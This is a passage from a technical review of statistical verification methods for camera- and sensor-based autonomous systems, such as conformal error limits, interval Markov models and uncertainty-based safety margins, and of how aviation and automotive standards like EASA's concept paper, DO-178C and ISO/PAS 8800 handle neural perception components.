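*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, December 2025) avoids this by dividing the states into regions. For each region, it takes the largest error there from each run that passes through and computes a conformal limit from these values. The regions' permitted failure rates must add up to 5 percent, so by the union bound all the limits hold together in at least 95 percent of runs. Because there are fewer regions than time steps, each region gets a larger share of the 5 percent than each time step would.

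The genetic algorithm that chooses the boundaries can also give a larger share to a region with large errors, which lowers that region's limit. It gives most weight to regions that the system visits often or early, because early uncertainty grows with each later step. Geng and colleagues use one set of runs for this search and another to compute the limits. If both used the same runs, the algorithm could choose boundaries that happen to suit the errors in those runs, and the limits would be too low for new runs.

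Geng and colleagues then pass the limits to Verisig, a tool that computes all the states a system can reach if every error stays within the limit for its region. When a set of possible states overlaps a boundary between regions, Verisig has to compute what follows from each part separately. They keep the number of branches manageable by merging similar sets into a larger one that contains them all.

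They tested the method on two simulated systems. One is the mountain car, which has to swing between two hills to gain speed while a network estimates its position from a camera image. The other system is a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using a laser scanner. For each system, they recorded 4,000 runs and kept half for testing. The table compares the smallest reachable sets they obtained with the smallest from an existing method, whose limits vary with time:

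| | Mountain car, limits by state | Mountain car, limits by time | Racing car, limits by state | Racing car, limits by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total size of reachable sets | 4.36 | 5.51 | 2.456 m² | 2.469 m² |
| Guaranteed distance from the wall | – | – | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Test runs within the limits | 95.2% | 94.2% | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Computing time (hours) | 256 | 48 | 213 | 196 |

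For the mountain car, limits by state reduced the reachable sets by a fifth but took five times as long to compute. Limits by state also need enough regions, because with only two, the sets were larger than with limits by time. For the racing car, the sets were almost the same size, and the guaranteed distance from the wall grew by about a centimetre.

Because the car steered using the network's estimates during the calibration runs, the error limits cover the states that the network's errors lead to. A new controller may take the car into other states, so engineers would have to record new runs.

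The limits do not cover a new environment. Geng and colleagues blurred the mountain car's images to imitate distribution shift, and the network had not been trained on blurred images. But the calibration runs had the same blur, so the guarantee applies to an environment the researchers had already measured. If they had calibrated on sharp images and the blur had appeared later, they could no longer have claimed the 95 percent guarantee.

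### Checking an old model against new data

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao, Mitra and Ruchkin) proposes a way to estimate the probability that a safety calculation made for a vehicle in one environment still applies when the vehicle moves to another.

They start with a table of how often each estimate occurs in each state, as in the taxiing study, but replace every probability with an interval. They also use a mountain car, with random noise in the images and a known speed. They divide its positions and speeds into 1,008 cells and record 100 position estimates in each. If 20 of the 100 fall into one error class, the true probability of that class is between about 13 and 29 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Their intervals are wider than this because the intervals for all 11 error classes in a cell should hold at the same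 time.

The resulting model is an interval Markov decision process. A model checker then computes the worst-case probability of failure, using the probabilities within the intervals that make failure most likely and, where a cell has several possible successors, the most harmful one. Suppose two dangerous estimates in a row cause a failure, and 10 percent of the estimates in the data are dangerous, with an interval from 5 to 15 percent. The measured rate gives a failure probability of 0.1² = 1 percent, and the worst case gives 0.15² = 2.25 percent.

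Peper and colleagues report that the mountain car reaches its goal within 200 steps with a worst-case probability of 99.91 percent from each of two starting states. In both states, the car is already climbing the last slope at or near top speed and needs only a few more steps, so the result provides little evidence about the swinging between hills that makes the task hard.

The intervals are also less certain than their stated confidence level. The published algorithm divides the permitted error rate α among the estimates within a cell, but not among the cells. With α at 5 percent, up to about 50 of the 1,008 cells could have an interval that misses the true probability.

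To check the model in a new environment, the researchers record runs there with known true states. For each cell, they first assume that every combination of probabilities is equally likely, then use Bayes' rule to update that assumption with the new counts. They then draw many combinations from the updated distribution and count how many lie within the old intervals. If 70 percent do, there is a 70 percent probability that the old model describes the network's behaviour in that cell.

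The resulting guarantee is that, with confidence of at least 1 − γ, the system meets its requirement in at least a share 1 − β of its runs in the new environment. The worst-case calculation gives β, and the new data give γ. For example, engineers might be 80 percent confident that at least 95 percent of runs succeed. In this example, there is up to a 20 percent chance that the new environment lies outside the model, in which case the old calculation gives no information about the success rate. Wider intervals make a new environment more likely to fit the model but also worsen the worst case.

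For the mountain car, Peper and colleagues collected new data only with the original image noise. They tested shifted environments on a simpler system without images, in which an agent must come within 2 units of a target without hitting the barriers behind it. To create a shift, they added a constant offset to the agent's noisy estimates of the target's position.

| Environment | Data sets | Successful runs | Confidence that the old model applies |
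|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 4 | 100% | 65 to 78% |
| Shifted by 2.45 to 3.00 units | 10 | 50.5% down to 2.5% | 0% |

The confidence separates the two groups perfectly, but the researchers left out offsets between 0 and 2.45 because they could not determine whether those environments lay inside the model. These smaller shifts would be the hardest to notice in practice. At the larger offsets, at least half of the runs failed, so engineers could have detected those shifts by counting failures.

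Direct counting also gives a stronger result in the familiar environment. The old model guarantees a success rate of only 58 percent, with at most 78 percent confidence. All the new runs succeeded, which shows a success rate above 99.4 percent with 99 percent confidence. The two-level guarantee would be more useful where engineers can collect labelled images but can't yet let the network steer, since the check requires only pairs of true states and estimates.

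The table gives the median confidence over all cells, which Peper and colleagues chose because cells with few data would make the minimum very low. But their theorem requires the model to fit in every cell. The median can be 78 percent even if the network fails completely in 40 percent of the cells, for example wherever the camera faces the sun. Even the minimum would only be an upper limit on the probability that all cells fit at once.

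### Known conditions in an unknown order

Engineers can also measure the network in several environments beforehand. Watson and colleagues made separate tables for TaxiNet on bright and dark taxiways, and they show how to combine such tables when the order of the conditions is unknown.

For each condition, they analyse a stretch of fixed length, such as 20 steps in the dark. A matrix A gives the probability of getting from each safe state to each other safe state by the end of the stretch. A vector b gives the probability of failing from each state. If x is the distribution of starting states, the failure probability is x·b. Two stretches in a row have the matrix and vector

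(A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂)

because the system either fails in the first stretch or survives it and may then fail in the second. Once engineers have analysed each condition, they can compute the result for any sequence by multiplying matrices.

For an unknown sequence, Watson and colleagues look for a set of starting distributions that works like an invariant. From every distribution in the set, each condition must cause failure with probability at most ε, and the runs that survive must end in a distribution that is also in the set. After k stretches in any order, the failure probability is then at most

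1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

The paper's example has two safe states, with failure probabilities of 0.2 and 0.1 per stretch. If neither state ever has a probability above 70 percent, ε is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. The paper gives 0.15, which is too low. Over four stretches, the limit is 1 − 0.83⁴, or about 53 percent.

For the taxiing aircraft, ε is 0.01 if every stretch is bright and 0.306 if each may be bright or dark, provided that the aircraft starts from a suitable distribution. Over five stretches, or 100 steps, the limits rise to about 5 and 84 percent. The limit for mixed light is too high to support a safety claim, but it holds for every order of bright and dark stretches.

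Another example applies the method to a simulated racing car, with left turns, right turns and straights as the conditions. The result covers any track made of these segments, even if nobody has tested the car on it. ε is 0.13 per segment with only right turns and straights but 0.74 with left turns, so a designer would work on left turns first.

The method extends a guarantee to new combinations of known conditions, but engineers have to list the conditions in advance and collect a labelled data set for each. At dusk, TaxiNet might make errors that it doesn't make in bright light or in the dark, and the limit would not cover them. Watson and colleagues leave gradual changes in the environment to future work.

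### A margin that grows with the network's uncertainty

Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, present a controller that needs no true states from the new environment. They build on the barrier condition of Dean and colleagues, in which the controller keeps a margin for errors up to a fixed limit ε. ATOM-CBF instead computes ε from each measurement y:

ε(y) = φ·Unc(y)

Unc(y) is a score that should be high when the measurement is unlike the training data. One version of the method trains five networks from different random starting points and measures how much their estimates disagree. Another, named SCOD, uses a single network and checks whether its estimate depends on combinations of weights that the training data did little to determine. The factor φ is the largest ratio of error to score on labelled data from the familiar environment. (Yun and Azizan compute it separately for distance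 and angle and then combine the two margins.)

In the first experiment, a one-tenth-scale car with a laser scanner has to drive around an obstacle. According to the calibration figures, the average margin for distance in the familiar environment is about 16 centimetres with SCOD and 18 with five networks. With unfamiliar obstacles, SCOD's score rises to about 2.5 times its usual value, and the disagreement between the five networks often rises tenfold or more. The margins then grow to about 40 centimetres with SCOD and 1.8 metres with the five networks.

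Yun and Azizan trained the network on small round obstacles and tested it on much larger squares, triangles and stars, with 1,000 simulated runs for each controller:

| | No margin | Margin from SCOD | Margin from five networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 63.6% | 96.1% | 33.7% |
| Got stuck | 18.4% | 3.9% | 66.3% |
| Hit the obstacle | 18.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Steps with the distance error within the margin | – | 20.6% | 70.3% |

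In the second experiment, a four-legged robot with a camera encountered a cube in fog-like light after its network had trained on spheres in clear scenes. The robot collided in 97 of 100 runs without a margin and in no runs with either kind of margin.

These results are encouraging, but Yun and Azizan claim only empirical safety. The theorem of Dean and colleagues requires the error to stay within the margin at all times, but with SCOD the distance error did so in only a fifth of the steps. The theorem therefore doesn't explain why the car avoided the obstacles. Perhaps even a margin that was too small made it turn away early enough. The experiments also don't include a controller with a fixed margin, so they don't show how much of the benefit comes from adapting the margin.

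The choice of calibration data matters too. Before computing φ, Yun and Azizan discard measurements with unusually high or low scores. When they kept almost all of them, the distance factor for SCOD more than doubled and only 28 percent of runs reached the goal. But some of the discarded measurements have a low score but a considerable error. The network is confident and wrong in these cases, which is where a margin based on uncertainty offers the least protection.

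### What labels from the new environment are for

A network's estimates can be wrong throughout a new environment even when its uncertainty scores are low. Suppose a network was trained only on runways 45 metres wide, and the aircraft approaches one that is 60 metres wide. From 1,200 metres away, this runway looks as wide as a familiar one does from 900 metres. If nothing else in the image reveals the difference, the network estimates 900 metres. Its uncertainty score stays low because the image resembles the training images, so engineers need the true distance to discover the error.

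No method can therefore guarantee safety in an unseen environment from images alone, without an assumption about how that environment differs from the old one. If 95 percent of the new runs were like the old ones, for example, a conformal limit with 90 percent confidence would still hold in at least 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5 percent of the new runs, but engineers would need evidence for the 95 percent figure.

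| Method | Labelled data needed from the new environment | What it provides there |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | at least 19 runs for one limit with 95% confidence | a new error limit |
| Interval Markov model | enough estimates in every cell | an estimate of whether the old guarantee applies |
| Composition of scenarios | none for listed conditions, a data set for each new one | a failure limit for any order of the listed conditions |
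| ATOM-CBF | none | a wider margin, without a guarantee |

The 19 runs are enough if engineers use the largest error from each run. If they divide the 5 percent equally among seven regions, they need at least 139 runs through each.

Once engineers have labelled runs from the new environment, they can check the old limit and compute a new one. If the controller tolerates errors up to the new limit, the proof of system correctness still applies. If not, they have to change the controller or the network, or exclude the new conditions from the operational design domain, as the landing study did with glare. A margin like ATOM-CBF's may reduce collisions while they collect the data, but without labels they can't say by how much.

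## Certification: what regulators accept as a specification

A manufacturer that has measured a network's errors still has to convince others that those errors are acceptable. A regulator decides this for aircraft, while car manufacturers usually base their safety argument on ISO standards. The established rules in both industries are designed for software that starts from a written requirement.

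### From a hazard to a line of code

Under ISO 26262, developers begin with hazards, such as following another vehicle too closely. They rate the risk of each hazard on a scale of automotive safety integrity levels, from ASIL A to ASIL D, set a safety goal to address it, and refine the goal into requirements for the system and then for the software. The final safety case traces the code back to the hazards. As Salay and Czarnecki explain, the standard focuses on making the remaining risk acceptable through rigorous development rather than on measuring the software's error rate. A higher ASIL requires more rigour.

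The aviation software standard DO-178C, known in Europe as ED-12C, assigns software a level from A to E based on the worst failure the software can contribute to. At the stricter levels, developers refine the requirements until a programmer can code from them, and link each one to the code that implements it. They derive tests from the requirements and check that these tests exercise all the code.

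With a trained network, this chain breaks between the requirements and the weights. The program that runs the network can satisfy the standard, because matrix multiplication has an exact definition. But the network's behaviour depends on millions of weights, and no requirement explains why a particular weight has its value. Code coverage is also much less informative, because a typical image network performs the same operations on every image, so one photograph exercises almost all the code. A top-level requirement such as "detect the runway" also runs into the grounding problem.

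A complete specification would solve only part of this problem. By Salay and Czarnecki's weighted count, 97 percent of ISO 26262's testing methods would then apply to an uninterpretable network, but only 26 percent of its verification methods would. Verification methods such as code inspection require an engineer to understand the implementation.

### A runway network as a test case

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight-control software, examined how to approve such a network in two joint projects between 2019 and 2021. They used Daedalean's landing system as the example in the first project and its system for detecting other aircraft in the second. Daedalean later studied the landing system with the FAA. Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) describe the result in *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General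 Aviation Autoland*. They worked for Daedalean, so their report is a developer's account of its own product. The report also states that it is not FAA policy.

The system guides small aircraft to hard-surface runways by day, in weather clear enough to fly by eye. One network finds runways in the camera image. A second extracts the geometry of the selected runway from a 512 × 512 pixel section. Conventional code converts this geometry into the aircraft's position and orientation, filters the result over time, and shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the planned glide path.

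Developers usually draw conventional development as a V, with requirements refined on the way down and tested on the way up. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes how the joint projects turned the V into a W by adding steps for the network. Developers collect data according to the requirements, choose metrics, train candidate networks, and evaluate the selected one on a test set. They then convert it for the aircraft's hardware and verify it again, because conversion can change its behaviour. Finally, they check that the data matched the requirements and that they used it correctly.

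### What stands in for the specification

An operational design domain defines the permitted images indirectly. For the landing system, EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning lists altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather, plus the brightness and contrast of the image. Brightness and contrast are needed because the camera's images differ from what the pilot sees. During a test flight in difficult light, the images looked darker than the scene did to people on board because the camera's exposure time was limited to 5 milliseconds.

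The developers choose these parameters in advance, whereas Li, Yang and colleagues, in their landing study, computed the range of light in which their contract held. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that an explicit list of parameters can miss aspects of the scene. They suggest also learning a description of the domain from unlabelled images, which would probably capture more but be harder to interpret.

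Requirements on the data replace some of the missing requirements on the code. People mark the four corners of the runway in every image, and reviewers check the labels by hand and with statistical sampling. One group creates the training data and an independent group creates the test set, which the developers can't access. The split between training and test data also accounts for runways and landings, so that the test measures more than how well the network has memorized familiar runways.

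The error target is the least developed part. EASA suggests precision and recall for detecting a runway, and an overlap measure for the box around it. For the second network, the FAA project expressed requirements as conditions on the distribution of absolute errors over sequences of frames. EASA notes that neither project report on the landing system explicitly set out complete requirements for the system and its parts, although these would be central to a real assessment.

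### Does test performance carry over?

EASA also expects developers to state a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse the network may do on new images than during development. Balduzzi and colleagues give the general form:

P(E_out − E_in < ε) > 1 − δ

E_in is the average error on the development data, and E_out is the expected error on all images from the operational design domain, weighted by how often they occur. The gap between them is smaller than ε with probability above 1 − δ.

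The size of ε depends on how the developers obtain the bound. Suppose each image has an error between 0 and 1, and training selects one of K possible networks using N independent images. A standard bound is then

ε = √(ln(K/δ) / 2N)

A network with a million 32-bit weights can take 2^32,000,000 forms, so for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001 the formula requires about 110 billion images. If the developers instead fix the network first and then test it on new images, K is 1 and about 34,500 images are enough, the same number as in the landing study. EASA describes the landing project's approach as a combination of "complexity-based" and "evaluation-based" arguments. In practice, the approach relies mostly on evaluation because it requires far fewer images, but the smaller number is valid only if the test set stays hidden during development.

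Even a tight bound limits only the average error, and only for images from the same distribution as the test set.

### How rare errors have to be

The hazard analysis helps determine how rare errors must be. EASA says the landing system can contribute to failures up to "hazardous", the second most severe category. FAA guidance for the lightest single-engine aircraft allows a hazardous failure about once in 100,000 flight hours. For large airliners, the usual figure is once in 10 million.

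To estimate roughly what the limit for light aircraft could mean for the network, suppose each flight hour includes one two-minute approach and the camera takes ten images a second, or 1,200 per approach.

| When guidance becomes hazardous | Highest permitted share of bad images |
|---|---|
| After any bad image | 1 in 120 million |
| After ten bad images in a row, if errors are independent | about 15 percent |
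| After ten bad images in a row, if errors always come in bursts of ten | 1 in 12 million |

To demonstrate the first rate with 95 percent confidence, engineers would need about 360 million independent test images without a bad one. The second would be easy to demonstrate, but errors here are probably no more independent than they were on the dark taxiway. A target for single images therefore means little on its own, so Balduzzi and colleagues also estimate how long errors persist and analyse the filter together with the network.

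The flight tests were too few to establish such rates. In March 2021, a Cessna 182 made 18 approaches on two flights in Florida. Balduzzi and colleagues report that the system performed well and that they understood the failures. Even 18 flawless approaches would have ruled out only failure rates above about 15 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

### Monitoring in operation

The guarantees hold only inside the operational design domain, so a separate component checks for images unlike the development data. Other monitors check the sensors and the image, control whether the guidance is shown, and signal when the pilot should abandon the landing.

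EASA also wants developers to decide which data the aircraft should record, so that they can keep assessing safety in service. The landing system can compare its position with GPS and, where available, with the radio-based instrument landing system. Developers can then examine the images for which the difference is too large to be explained by the limited precision of those systems. The comparison could also reveal errors that an image monitor would miss because the images look ordinary.

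### The aviation rules at the end of 2026

EASA published Issue 02, the current version of its concept paper, on 6 March 2024, according to Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them, and leaves more advanced automation to a later issue. EASA describes the paper's objectives as usable but not definitive, and can apply them to individual certification projects. For a perception component, the objectives include a defined operational design domain, traceable and representative data, a generalisation bound, and tests of stability and robustness.

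Formal rulemaking has begun with EASA's first proposal, which the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates to 10 November 2025. The proposal responds to the EU's AI Act with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. They apply to AI in general, so a camera network would have to meet the same kind of requirements as other AI components. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to bring this framework into the rules for each area of aviation.

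The aviation industry's own standard for AI is late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which publish many of the technical standards for aircraft, formed a joint committee in 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* explained why existing standards can't reliably be used for AI. The new standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324, was open for comment in August 2025, when the committee was aiming for June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. A companion document on use cases is due in mid-2027.

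EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) calls the draft a process standard. Such a standard sets out the steps developers of a perception component should take and the evidence they should produce, but they still have to work out how many metres of error their aircraft can tolerate.

### The standards for road vehicles

ISO 26262 addresses malfunctions. In Tempe, Uber's software was designed to discard the pedestrian's earlier positions, so the car could misjudge her path without any part malfunctioning. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such hazards, which arise from the intended function or from foreseeable misuse, and lists an insufficient specification as a possible cause.

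For a perception component, ISO 21448 requires developers to look for triggering conditions, such as glare or an unusual pedestrian, that could lead to dangerous behaviour. They test the known dangerous scenarios, reduce the risk, and then argue that the remaining unknown ones are rare enough. Salay and Czarnecki noted in 2018 that the draft standard considered perception limitations for the vehicle as a whole and set no specific requirements for software development.

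ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, deals directly with AI components. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. It builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Under it, developers derive safety requirements for the AI component from those of the vehicle, describe the inputs the component will receive, manage its data throughout development, monitor it in use, and combine the evidence in an assurance argument. The requirements for a pedestrian detector could include the detection rate needed at each distance, which the developers have to derive from their own car's speed, brakes and planner.

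### Official evidence and formal contracts

Much of the evidence in the landing project could support an assume-guarantee proof:

| Evidence | Its use in the proof | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | describes the permitted environments E | factors missing from the list |
| Independent labelled test set | tests conformance | which errors count as violations |
| Generalisation bound | limits the violation rate on new images | images from a different distribution |
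| Tests after conversion | show that the version on the aircraft still conforms | which errors count as violations |
| Monitoring of images | checks that conditions are inside E | wrong estimates from ordinary images |
| Hazard analysis | limits how often dangerous guidance may occur | how large an error is dangerous |

Certification provides evidence of conformance that is in some respects stronger than the evidence in the research on contracts. It requires an independent test set and repeats the checks on the version that will fly, whereas the landing study by Li, Yang and colleagues used the same simulated images to fit its contract and to measure conformance.

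The relation A from the assume-guarantee rule is missing. With it, engineers could keep the same generalisation bound and change only the metric, counting an error of 1 when the pair lies outside A and 0 when it lies inside. E_out would then be the probability that the estimate violates the contract, and a test set would yield a conformance rate instead of an average error.

Some of the official evidence connects the error target to the rest of the system. The hazard analysis links the permitted failure rate to the consequences of failure, and a sensitivity analysis in the FAA project shows how errors in the runway's geometry change the estimated position. But a position error of 10 metres may be harmless two kilometres from the runway and dangerous just before touchdown. Engineers have to analyse how the aircraft responds to the guidance to find out where the error becomes dangerous, and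 EASA's objectives for the landing system do not explicitly require them to derive the error limit this way.

EASA currently classifies the landing system as an aid that only provides information, so the response also depends on the pilot. The pilot acts as the controller g, and nobody has a formula for g. If Daedalean connected the system to an autopilot, engineers would have a formula and could derive a contract from it. But EASA would then have to consider more severe failures and would probably place the system in a higher category.

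Developers also have little official guidance on deriving requirements for the network from the operating conditions. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) points out that EASA sets objectives but provides no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them. The paper identifies the link between the aircraft's operating conditions, the component's operational design domain and the network as a key remaining problem. A perception contract could supply part of that link.
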